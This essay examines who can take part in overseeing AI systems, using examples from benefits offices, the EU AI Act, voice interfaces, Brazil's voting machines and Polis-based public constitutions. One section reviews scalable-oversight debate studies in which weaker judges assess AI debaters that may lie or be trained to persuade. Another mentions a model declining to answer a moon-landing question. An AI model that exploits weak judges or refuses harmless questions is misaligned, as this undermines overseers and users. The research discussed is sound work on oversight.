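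Some critics doubt that human oversight works at all. Sterz and colleagues discuss Green's review of 41 policy documents, which found little evidence that people can reliably supervise AI systems. Green wanted such evidence before governments require human oversight. People often accept a system's output without checking it, and this automation bias gets worse as the system improves. If a system errs once in 200 cases, a caseworker who handles 20 cases a day will encounter an error about once every ten working days, so paying less attention is almost rational. Critics also fear that a human overseer mainly serves to make a flawed system look acceptable.

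*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues and adds that the job has to be worth doing. Overseers who find their work meaningful are more likely to stay attentive and want to do it well. This addition is sensible for paid staff but less useful for people who oversee a system only because it has made a decision about them.

### A button, an appeal and a panel

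The thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer is the easiest form of oversight to use and probably the weakest. A cardholder who presses it sees only one answer, and has a good reason to press it only if they can tell that the sum is wrong. They are free to press it, but doing so may have no effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a broken stop button. Whether the thumbs-down is a pseudo-option depends on what the developer does with the ratings, which the cardholder usually can't find out. Even a developer who uses the ratings can't tell from a thumbs-down why the cardholder pressed it.

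Suppose that a benefits office refuses a claim because its automated system has a record of wages from a job that the claimant lost in March. To challenge the refusal, the claimant needs to learn that it rests on those wages, but not how the system works. They already know better than anyone that the job has ended. If an independent tribunal can reverse the refusal, the claimant has real power, provided that they can meet the deadline and pay the rent in the meantime. The claimant wants to win, but their intentions matter less than an appointed overseer's would because somebody else decides the case.

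But an appeal corrects only one decision. Suppose that the same fault wrongly refuses 1,000 people, half of whom read with difficulty. If 10% of that half appeal and 30% of the others do, the tribunal will hear 200 cases. Even if everyone who appeals wins, 800 people will still have the wrong decision. Only 50 of the 200 appeals will come from people who read with difficulty, so an office that studied the appeals it lost would wrongly conclude that the fault mostly affected good readers.

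A citizen panel that only advises a company has the opposite weakness. Its members can speak freely, and the company can give them documents, expert witnesses and several weekends to think, so they may come to understand the system far better than the cardholder or the claimant does. But because the company may ignore their advice, they have influence at most. A promise to publish the advice and answer it in writing would give them a little more, since ignoring good advice would then cause the company some embarrassment.

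### Four jobs that need different skills

People use "oversight" to mean at least four jobs, and someone who is bad at one may be good at another. The table describes each job as done in the benefits office.

| Job | Example | What it mainly takes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the system | A caseworker decides whether to follow its recommendation | Knowing the procedure, staying alert, being willing to overrule it |
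| Auditing it | An analyst compares thousands of refusals to find a pattern | Statistics and access to the records |
| Contesting a decision | A claimant shows that the recorded wages are out of date | Knowing the facts of the case; finding the reason and the deadline in a letter |
| Setting its rules | A council decides whether a missing payslip should count against a claim | Weighing people's interests, with a right to take part |

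A person with low numeracy should not audit the refusals, but they should still be able to contest one or help decide the rule about payslips. Low literacy is a bigger obstacle to contesting, because the reason and the deadline usually arrive in a letter. A friend or adviser can read the letter to the claimant, but nobody else can supply the claimant's knowledge of their own case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise says that several people and organisations may share oversight, each with expertise matched to their task.

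Sharing the work also helps avoid conflicts between roles. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the hiring system. A caseworker with a target for closing claims has a similar problem, because each refusal they stop to question puts them further behind.

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) argues that current AI literacy teaching prepares people to work within existing systems but not to question or redirect them. The criticism seems right for staff courses, but a course on questioning a system would do little for a caseworker who has no authority to overrule it.

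### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers several of these conditions, but mainly for staff. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

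- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Sterz and colleagues find that these rules mostly match their conditions, except that the Act barely addresses intentions. They also note that the list in Article 14 covers understanding a system's output but not its input. In the benefits example, a caseworker could correctly interpret the recommendation to refuse and still miss the error, which is in the wage record.

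These duties do not bind anyone yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months for the listed uses, which include benefits decisions, and 12 months for AI in certain regulated products. The new date for a benefits office is December 2027.

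Article 4, on AI literacy, remains in a weaker form. Organisations that develop or use AI must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others who act for them. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that they need not guarantee each person reaches a particular level. An office could therefore comply by running a course even if some caseworkers did not understand it, at least until the stricter duty in Article 26 applies. Article 4 requires no AI literacy support for claimants, because it covers only the people who work with a system.

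### How hard the rules are to read

People can use a rule to challenge a system only if they can read it or find someone who will explain it. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, a common measure of readability, estimates the US school grade a reader needs from the length of sentences and words:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The list of overseers' abilities in Article 14 of the EU AI Act has five items, with 157 words and about 302 syllables in the version that Sterz and colleagues quote. If each item counts as a sentence, the list's Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 31.4 + 11.8 × 1.92 − 15.59, or about 19. American high school ends at grade 12, so grade 19 corresponds to about seven more years of study.

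That number is only a rough guide. The five items are grammatically one long sentence, and counting them as one raises the grade to a meaningless 68. The formula also doesn't account for what the words mean. It gives the item about a stop button grade 16 and the item about interpreting output grade 17, though almost anyone can picture a stop button and even lawyers may disagree about what correct interpretation requires. Grades don't convert directly to levels in the Survey of Adult Skills. The list was also written for developers and lawyers, so a good employer would give its overseers something plainer.

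Plainer wording is easy to write. The item about overriding the system scores about 16, while "You can decide not to use the system. You can also ignore, change or undo its result" scores about 4. But the plainer version doesn't help a caseworker decide when to overrule the system any more than the original does. To decide that, a caseworker needs examples of past errors and time to look at the record.

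### Helping people judge what they cannot check

Even a clear explanation may not be enough when the person judging knows much less than the system does. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of the methods they have tested most. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner. Researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. They usually compare debate with advice from a single model, which argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

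The best results come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The AI debaters could read and quote the full text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers recruited 30 people through a referral-based platform and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers.

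Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people with strong existing beliefs. They chose 68 people from a pool of 650 in the United States. Half of the 68 accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. All 68 first judged claims with help from a single AI adviser. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasons clearly.

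Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a less selective group in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, they recruited 507 people through Prolific, all with English as their first language and an approval rate of at least 95% for earlier work on the site. Each person judged one dispute about a little-known development in science or technology, and about half began with a false belief about the topic.

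The table gives the share of correct answers without and then with help.

| Task and judges | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen stories, 21 people | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Unseen stories, AI judges | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| COVID-19 claims, 68 people (51 for debate) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Little-known science, online participants | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

People did better with a debate in all three studies, while a single adviser helped only with the stories. These gains are uncertain, though. In the story experiment, the 60% comes from a separate run with fewer questions. In the COVID-19 study, the debate judges were a selected group who had already practised the task. Based on the percentages, only about 92 people in the science study judged a debate on the question they then answered. Of these, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The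 improvement is statistically significant, but the margin of error on the final 57.6% is about ten percentage points, so the judges' true accuracy after the debate may be little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The stories also suited debate unusually well, because the debaters had the text, the judges did not, and the judges could trust the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent another version of the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser on every task. Compared with letting judges answer alone, it helped when the judge lacked a source text, but gave small gains or none on most other tasks, including mathematics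 and logic. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%.

Comparing debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time also favours debate. A judge who always believed an assistant that was right 95% of the time would be more accurate than any debate result in the table. An earlier paper, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone or people alone. Debate seems most useful when nobody knows how often an assistant is right, or when it may have been trained to persuade. Khan and colleagues found that making the models more persuasive raised AI judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it with a single adviser.

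Voting may help more than discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people talk to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues also improved accuracy by pooling judgments, reaching up to 98% with six judges. As with any majority vote, these gains depend on judges making different mistakes.

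All these debates were in writing. The story transcripts were up to 900 words long and the science debates about 600, with each side contradicting the other. Comparing sources that disagree is typical of Level 3 in literacy, and more than half of adults do not reach that level. Two of the studies also selected judges partly for how well they explained themselves. Debate can help people who lack knowledge of a subject, but there is little evidence yet that it helps people who find reading hard.

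### Relying on a checker

Specialists also meet arguments they cannot check themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain it. At five seconds a line and forty hours a week, a mathematician would need more than eleven years to read it. A computer checked it instead, using Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof.

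People still had to confirm that the statement in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. According to *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. The statement is far shorter than the proof, so mathematicians could examine it themselves and leave checking the proof to the program.

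This still seems to count as oversight, because the mathematicians understood the question, had good evidence that the checker answers such questions correctly, and could reject the result if it failed. Anyone with the code and enough computing power could also repeat the check without the company's permission.

A claimant who takes a refusal letter to a welfare adviser is in a similar position. The claimant may not understand the regulations, but knows what the adviser is supposed to find out, can go to another adviser, and decides whether to appeal. It would be different if the benefits office told claimants that its own software had reviewed every refusal and found no errors. Claimants would then have to trust the office's check as well as its decision, because they could not choose the checker, see what it had looked for or act on a different answer.

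People can also test a checker without being able to do its work. A tester can hide wrong refusals among real ones and ask the checker to find them. A checker that missed 5% of such errors would have less than a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95 to the power of 59 is about 0.048), so a perfect score on 59 hidden errors is good evidence that it misses fewer than 5%. The result holds only for errors like the hidden ones, and a checker that spots outdated wages may miss a misread disability form. Claimants are well placed to suggest what to hide, because they know which mistakes have happened to them.

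## Whether voice interfaces widen oversight

A claimant who struggles to read a refusal letter may still manage to explain over the phone that the job listed in their file ended in March. Computers can now transcribe speech and read text aloud, so voice interfaces could open oversight to people who can't use written rating forms or appeal letters.

A developer or public body could use voice to collect ratings, take complaints or gather views on the rules. For ratings, it could play two answers and ask which is better, and callers could reply with a word or a key press. Callers making complaints usually know the facts, but it would have to record names, dates and amounts correctly. Callers giving views on the rules, such as whether a missing payslip should count against a claim, might talk for several minutes each, and someone would have to combine hundreds of recordings without losing the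 reasons people gave.

### From a spoken complaint to a written record

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. It counts every word equally. Suppose the claimant says, "I have not worked there since the third of March." The word error rate is 10% if the computer leaves out "not", which reverses the meaning, or if it writes "their" instead of "there", which changes nothing important.

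Nobody reading the transcript would notice the missing "not", because the remaining words make a normal sentence. Readers can also miss an error when the computer substitutes a wrong word for the right one. Word substitutions made up 83% to 87% of the errors by three leading systems in a contest on Chinese dialects, according to *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026).

Suppose a complaint depends on five words: "not", the day, the month, the employer's name and the amount. If each word has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all five will be right 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). That falls to 33% if the chance of error is 20%, and to 13% if it is one in three. These percentages are only a rough guide, because real errors tend to cluster, and names and numbers are often harder than ordinary words.

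Translation can add further errors. Hindi uses the same word, *kal*, for yesterday and tomorrow, and listeners usually tell which is meant from the verb. If the software transcribes the verb ending incorrectly, a translator who sees only the transcript may choose the wrong day and misstate whether an event came before or after a deadline.

A summary can be accurate and still leave out the most useful complaint. If 280 callers complain about long waits and 20 say the office used out-of-date wage figures, a summary of the "main concerns" might mention only the waits.

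The office can catch some of these errors by reading the final version of the record back to the caller, translated into the caller's language. Checking only the first transcript would miss anything lost later. The office should also ask about the crucial facts one by one, since a tired caller may say yes to a long summary to finish the call. Medhi Thies (2014), in *User Interface Design for Low-literate and Novice Users*, describes an automated phone survey of Indian job seekers that asked people to confirm their answers. About 4% of the recorded answers were wrong. The errors came from free speech and numbers with several digits, not from multiple-choice questions.

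### Whose speech computers get wrong

In 2005 the best speech recognition systems got 20% to 30% of words wrong. The best now average about 4.4% on a standard set of tests, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), but they do much worse in many languages. The table gives the lowest error rate any tested system achieved for each kind of speech.

| Speech | Lowest word error rate | Source |
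|---|---|---|
| Standard tests, read aloud | About 2% | *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* |
| Standard tests, spontaneous | 5–12% | *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* |
| Hindi, phone conversations | 5.0% | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Bhojpuri, phone conversations | 18.4% | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Maithili, phone conversations | 24.7% | Bhogale and colleagues |
| Swahili, mostly conversation | 7.1% | Awobade and colleagues |
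| Zulu, mostly conversation | 20.2% | Awobade and colleagues |
| Yoruba, mostly conversation | 27.1% | Awobade and colleagues |

The Indian figures come from *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 systems on recordings of more than 36,000 people. It accepted alternative spellings, which lowers the error rates somewhat, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

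Average error rates varied by district, from about 4% to 44%. Some migrants had even higher rates, such as 55% to 65% for speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a central Indian language, living in Tamil Nadu in the south. Income made little difference, though richer speakers had slightly more errors, perhaps because they mixed more English into their speech. A voice service might therefore work well for a poor Hindi speaker in Delhi but badly for a richer Maithili speaker in Bihar.

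In *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), the best system averaged 23.8% errors across 14 African languages, and the next best 32.1%. The best system belongs to the researchers' own company, which is a reason for some caution. Its error rate was 16% for general sentences, 20% for sentences containing numbers and 23% for those containing names, so it did worse on the kind of sentence that a complaint depends on. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available models on 39 African languages, and even the best got about a third of words wrong. On average, then, speakers of these languages get roughly the accuracy that the best systems offered in 2005.

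Speech recognition error rates also vary by accent within one language. According to *TRIDENT* (2025), Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that five commercial systems got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets.

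Newer systems were sometimes far worse for particular speakers. For one accent, the error rate rose by 65 points between one system and a later one from a different developer. A benefits office that changed supplier could therefore unknowingly make its phone line useless to some callers unless it first tested the new system on their speech. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites other research that finds more errors for second-language speakers and for people with speech disorders or cognitive impairment.

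More recordings from the people concerned can make speech recognition much more accurate. *TRIDENT* cites a project that collected about 43 hours of Jamaican Patois. A standard model got 89% of words wrong, while a smaller one trained on these recordings got 30% wrong. But by the project's own formula, each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by only about 17%, so halving the error rate would take roughly 13 times as much speech.

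### Difficulties that remain without text

Even perfect speech recognition would not make a service usable for everyone. Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues asked 58 people in Bangalore who could read little or nothing to complete a mobile banking transaction (*Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users*, 2011). Nobody succeeded with text menus, 72% succeeded with a spoken dialogue, and everyone succeeded with pictures.

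In this experiment, 28% failed with the spoken version. Some people did not understand the banking terms or how the service worked, and the automated voice couldn't explain. Transcription errors weren't the cause, because a hidden person did the speech recognition. Those who succeeded by voice were faster and needed less help than those using pictures, who were often afraid of breaking the phone and needed encouragement to press a key. This falls short of the goal Medhi Thies, Sagar and Toyama set in an earlier project, *Text-free User Interfaces for Illiterate and Semi-literate users*, that a first-time user should need no help from anyone.

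Limited schooling also seems to affect how people navigate a service. Medhi Thies, Lakshmanan and colleagues, in *Some Evidence for Impact of Limited Education on Hierarchical User Interface Navigation*, gave 60 people from low-income communities in India a reading test and a test of abstract patterns. Both scores predicted how well people could find items in text-free nested menus. The least literate group gave more than twice as many correct responses, in half the time, when all 40 items appeared in a single list instead of nested menus. This correlation doesn't prove that schooling caused the difference, and unfamiliarity with computers may explain part of it.

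A phone line that offers "two for benefits", then "three for decisions", then "one for appeals" is also a nested menu, and callers have to remember the options because they can't see them. A better line might open with one question, such as "What went wrong?", and leave the sorting to staff. But Medhi Thies describes a farming service in Gujarat whose users clearly preferred pressing keys to speaking, partly because they found it unnatural to say single-word commands to a computer. In another project, speech worked well for choosing a crop by name but otherwise gave people too much to remember.

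### Karya's workers as judges

Karya, a nonprofit launched in Bengaluru in 2021, recruits people whom most rating projects miss. TIME reported that it sells language data to technology companies, offers the work first to the poorest people, and passes on what remains after its costs. Workers earn at least $5 an hour and receive more if Karya resells their data. Karya says that by July 2026 it had signed up more than 200,000 people in India and paid $4.42 million in wages. That averages at most about $22 each, or less than five hours' work at $5 an hour, so many of them have probably done very little.

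Karya widens the range of incomes and languages more clearly than the range of reading skill. NDTV explains that a typical first task is to read simple sentences aloud in one's own language. A person who cannot read could not do this task.

Karya's workers also judged AI answers for *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which collected about 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. To compare answers, a worker saw two on a smartphone, chose the better one or a tie, and recorded the reason aloud. Three people judged each pair. Most of the workers who were asked for feedback found comparing answers easier than scoring a single answer on several qualities.

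When both answers contained invented facts, the AI judge, GPT-4, still rated one better than the other 87% of the time, while the workers did so 53% of the time. Agreement among the workers was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and lower on questions about local culture.

PARIKSHA is good evidence that people in poor and rural communities can do this work, but weak evidence about people with low literacy. Watts and colleagues recorded no background information except native language, and the workers had to read the answers, although they spoke their reasons instead of writing them. For ethical reasons, the researchers also kept the workers away from toxic material and had GPT-4 do the safety ratings, so the workers had no say in which answers counted as harmful. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a later project in which a small group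 of Karya workers judged answers from health chatbots in three languages, because expert reviews often miss what ordinary users expect.

### The time it takes to listen

PARIKSHA capped answers at 300 words. At 150 words a minute, an answer of that length takes two minutes to hear, and a pair takes four. A person reading at 250 words a minute would finish both in under two and a half minutes and could then glance back to compare them. A listener who hears £1,268 halfway through the first answer and £1,240 halfway through the second hears the two figures two minutes apart. Nine answers of this length, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once, would take 18 minutes to hear.

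Developers can reduce the time or the burden on memory, but each way of doing so changes what the rating measures.

| Format | Listening time | What the rating measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two 300-word answers, heard once | 4 minutes | A preference that relies partly on memory |
| The same, each heard twice | 8 minutes | A more careful judgment than most users would make |
| Two 60-word answers | 48 seconds | A preference between short answers |
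| One 300-word answer, scored alone | 2 minutes | How good the answer seems on the listener's own scale |

Shortening answers for raters is attractive because many people who listen to an assistant would want short answers anyway. But if the assistant normally writes 300 words, a rating of a 60-word version is weak evidence about the full answer, which might contain a misleading exception near the end. Developers should use short versions for rating only if users will also hear short versions.

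Replay keeps the original answer intact, but it can cost workers money if they are paid by the item. PARIKSHA paid 10 rupees an item, and an item took about five minutes, so workers earned about 120 rupees an hour. A listener who needed ten minutes would earn half as much an hour. Paying by the hour would remove the pressure to skip the replay.

Listeners who score answers one at a time have less to remember, but they need a scale. Medhi Thies reports advice against rating scales such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", because they can be too abstract for people with little schooling. A developer could instead ask a concrete question, such as "What would you do first after hearing this?" The reply would show whether the listener had understood the answer, but not whether they liked it. For comparisons, the developer should reverse the order of the two answers for half the listeners,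 in case people favour the one they heard last.

### Brazil's voting machines

The best evidence that an interface can change whose choices count comes from elections in Brazil. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, studied the country's switch from paper ballots to electronic machines. On paper, people voting for a state legislator had to write a name or a five-digit number, guided only by written instructions. At the time, 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. With the machine, voters typed the number on a keypad like a telephone's and saw the candidate's photograph before confirming. If no candidate had that number, a message warned them.

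In 1998 Brazil had too few voting machines for everyone, so with few exceptions only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. Municipalities just above and just below that line were otherwise very similar, so Fujiwara could isolate the machines' effect. Just below the line, about 78% of votes for state legislators were valid. The machines raised this by about 12 percentage points, which means that more than half of the votes that would have been invalid were counted. The gain was 14.7 points in municipalities with more illiteracy and 9.2 points in those with less. Turnout did not change, and the share of valid votes did not jump at the line in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines.

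Fujiwara then compared states that got most of their voting machines in 1998 with states that got them later. The switch raised the share of state budgets spent on health care by an estimated 3.4 percentage points. More of the less educated mothers had over seven prenatal visits, and the share of their babies with low birth weight fell by half a percentage point. There were no such effects among mothers with more education.

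These later effects are less certain than the rise in valid votes. *Free or fair elections?* (2020) finds that bringing in more low-income voters does not necessarily increase public spending. It also finds larger increases in registered voters where machines were in use, which may mean that some people voted more than once. The machines seem to have made this kind of fraud more tempting while making another kind harder.

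The rise in valid votes has a clear parallel in AI, because a rating form can also discard the choices of people who are already taking part. Brazil's voting machines helped people without using speech. They showed pictures, used familiar number keys, took voters through one step at a time and let them correct mistakes, all of which a rating app could do too.

The parallel is weaker in other respects. Most voters already knew whom they wanted and only had to record their choice, while a rater has to understand two answers before preferring one. Voting is also compulsory for most Brazilians, so the machines reached people who were already at the polls, whereas people running a voice service have to persuade others to call. Most importantly, officials had to count every valid vote and the winners took office, while developers don't have to use the spoken ratings they collect.

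### Numbers, privacy and persuasion

Hearing text read aloud does not give people numeracy or specialist knowledge. A cardholder who hears both totals still has to know that interest is charged on earlier interest, and may find the sum harder without seeing the figures. In the studies that Medhi Thies reviews, most participants could read numbers of up to three digits even if they could read few words. Showing figures on the screen while a voice reads the rest would therefore help some people, though a four-digit figure such as £1,268 might still be too long for them to read.

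Speaking is also less private than pressing a key. Many of the people in those studies lived in homes of 100 to 150 square feet with five or six relatives, who would hear any complaint about a landlord or a husband. Anyone who knows the caller's voice can also identify them from a recording. Deleting the recording would protect the caller, but then nobody could check the transcript against it. One compromise is to delete the recording once the caller confirms the transcript, and to let people answer sensitive questions by pressing keys.

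A fluent, confident or warm voice might also make a wrong answer more convincing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that raters missed more errors in written answers with an assertive tone. Developers should at least use the same voice for both answers in a comparison. They could also test the effect by having two voices read the same wrong answer and counting how many listeners accept it from each.

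### Ratings, rules and complaints

Oversight requires access, understanding and power, and voice mainly improves access. It lets people who read with difficulty rate short answers on subjects they know. But recognition errors can weaken their influence. Suppose 80% of a group prefers the plainer of two answers, and speech recognition records the wrong choice for one caller in five. The recorded share is then 68% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%), so the group's preference looks weaker than it is. A filter for inconsistent raters might also remove the callers whose choices were misrecorded. Having callers press a key for each choice avoids most of these errors.

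Voice seems least suited to gathering separate callers' views on rules. Each caller speaks without hearing the other side, and whoever summarizes the calls has great influence over the result. Spoken discussion in an assembly may work better, because people can ask what a proposal means and object when someone misstates their view.

Complaints are the most promising use of voice interfaces, because callers already know what happened to them. An office may not need speech recognition if a live operator can take the complaints. In a second experiment by Medhi and colleagues, 13 literate health workers and hospital staff made errors in more than 4% of entries when they typed patient data into a phone, but in 0.45% when they dictated it to a live operator. An operator can also explain an unfamiliar term, which the automated voice in the banking experiment could not do.

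CGNet Swara, an Indian phone service that Medhi Thies describes, lets people in Chhattisgarh record news and grievances for others to hear. Some people play the messages on a loudspeaker so that neighbours can listen. The service received about 200 calls a day but only about three new recordings, so most callers used it to listen. Listening can still help oversight, because a claimant who hears that a neighbour's benefits stopped for the same reason as their own may realise that the fault is in the system.

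NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), an Indian government plan, envisages voice-first AI services for the country's 490 million informal workers by 2035. These could help a worker who cannot read to apply for a benefit. But a recording or transcript does not oblige an office to act, so to challenge a refusal the worker would also need a reference number for the call, a deadline for a human to reply, and a tribunal that accepts the recording as an appeal.

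## Whether public deliberation widens oversight

A mini-public brings together ordinary people, chosen by lot, to learn about a question, discuss it and give a considered view, whereas a phone line records complaints one caller at a time. The work of a mini-public is mostly spoken, so it might include people whom a written rating task would put off.

### How a mini-public works

Suppose the benefits office asks a mini-public whether its automated system should count a missing payslip against a claim. The organisers send letters to 10,000 randomly chosen addresses. A computer randomly selects 50 members from the people who accept, using quotas to match the local population on traits such as age, gender and schooling. Members get a briefing on the arguments on each side. They meet in groups of about ten, each with a moderator who keeps the discussion on topic and invites quieter people to speak.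 The groups agree on questions for a panel of experts, such as how often a payslip is missing because the employer never issued one. After hearing the answers, the members talk again and everyone votes.

An ordinary poll records only what people think before they deliberate. The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin combined polling with deliberation in the Deliberative Poll, which asks a random sample the same questions before and after a discussion that usually lasts a weekend. In an online vote on statements, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, but they don't have to answer anyone's arguments.

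*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains Fishkin's "trilemma", in which each method falls short on at least one of three goals: counting everyone equally, including as many people as possible, and having them think carefully. An election counts millions of people equally but doesn't make them consider the issue. A mini-public gives 50 people time to think but leaves out everyone else.

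### Agreement across opinion groups

Polis, a widely used tool for online votes on statements, looks for positions that people on different sides share. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out how it works. Participants agree, disagree or pass on each statement. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides them into two to five groups. For each statement and each group, it then estimates the chance that a member would agree:

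P(agree) = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half if nobody in the group has voted. Multiplying the estimates for all the groups gives the statement's group-informed consensus score. In the example below, everyone in a group of 1,000 and a group of 100 has voted.

| Statement | Agree, group of 1,000 | Agree, group of 100 | Overall support | Consensus score |
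|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A missing payslip should delay a claim" | 900 | 30 | 85% | 0.27 |
| "Staff should phone before refusing a claim" | 700 | 70 | 70% | 0.49 |

The first score is 901/1,002 × 31/102 and the second is 701/1,002 × 71/102. More people support delaying the claim, but it scores lower because most of the small group rejects it. Scores can be compared only within one vote, because each extra group multiplies the score by another fraction. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five.

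This protects only minorities that vote as a bloc. Polis does not measure literacy, so if people with low literacy vote much like everyone else, or disagree with others on only a few statements, the software will spread them across the groups and their shared objections will count for less. It also removes anyone who votes on fewer than seven statements, so a slow reader who gives up after six has no influence on the groups.

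### From public votes to a trained model

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input to AI, used Polis in 2023 to let the public write a model's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted on them. Moderators reduced these to 275 by removing statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or "too badly phrased to be understood", though they rewrote statements where they could. The researchers then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude.

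The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, so any systematic difference between the models should come from the rules. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and included a rule to prefer the answer that is "most easily understandable". Anthropic's had no comparable emphasis. That rule would help a tenant who needs a plain explanation of how to appeal against an eviction.

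The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's rules explained the evidence, while the other declined to answer. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well the public's model followed each rule, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet run such a test on models trained on constitutions. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from this project to Claude's constitution, according to its 2024 model card for Claude 3.

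The experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model, but weaker evidence that the process included people with little schooling. Huang and colleagues matched the sample to the population on age, gender, income and region, but not education. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have removed many people, who probably had less schooling on average. Participants also had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which gave quick readers a better chance of shaping the agenda.

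The make-up of such a sample can greatly affect which statements are adopted. The 1,002 participants formed two opinion groups, and a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. Even if one group was unanimous, at least 72% of the other had to agree. The smaller group could therefore block a statement that most participants supported, a protection that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates when it calls the process a kind of majority rule.

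A minority spread across both groups had less protection. Suppose 10% of each group read with difficulty, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the model would still learn it as a rule. If 26% of each group read with difficulty, the same share as among adults in the average OECD country, the score would be 0.74 × 0.74, or 0.55, and the model would not learn the rule. Which rules a model learns could therefore depend on who is recruited, even though literacy is not part of the formula.

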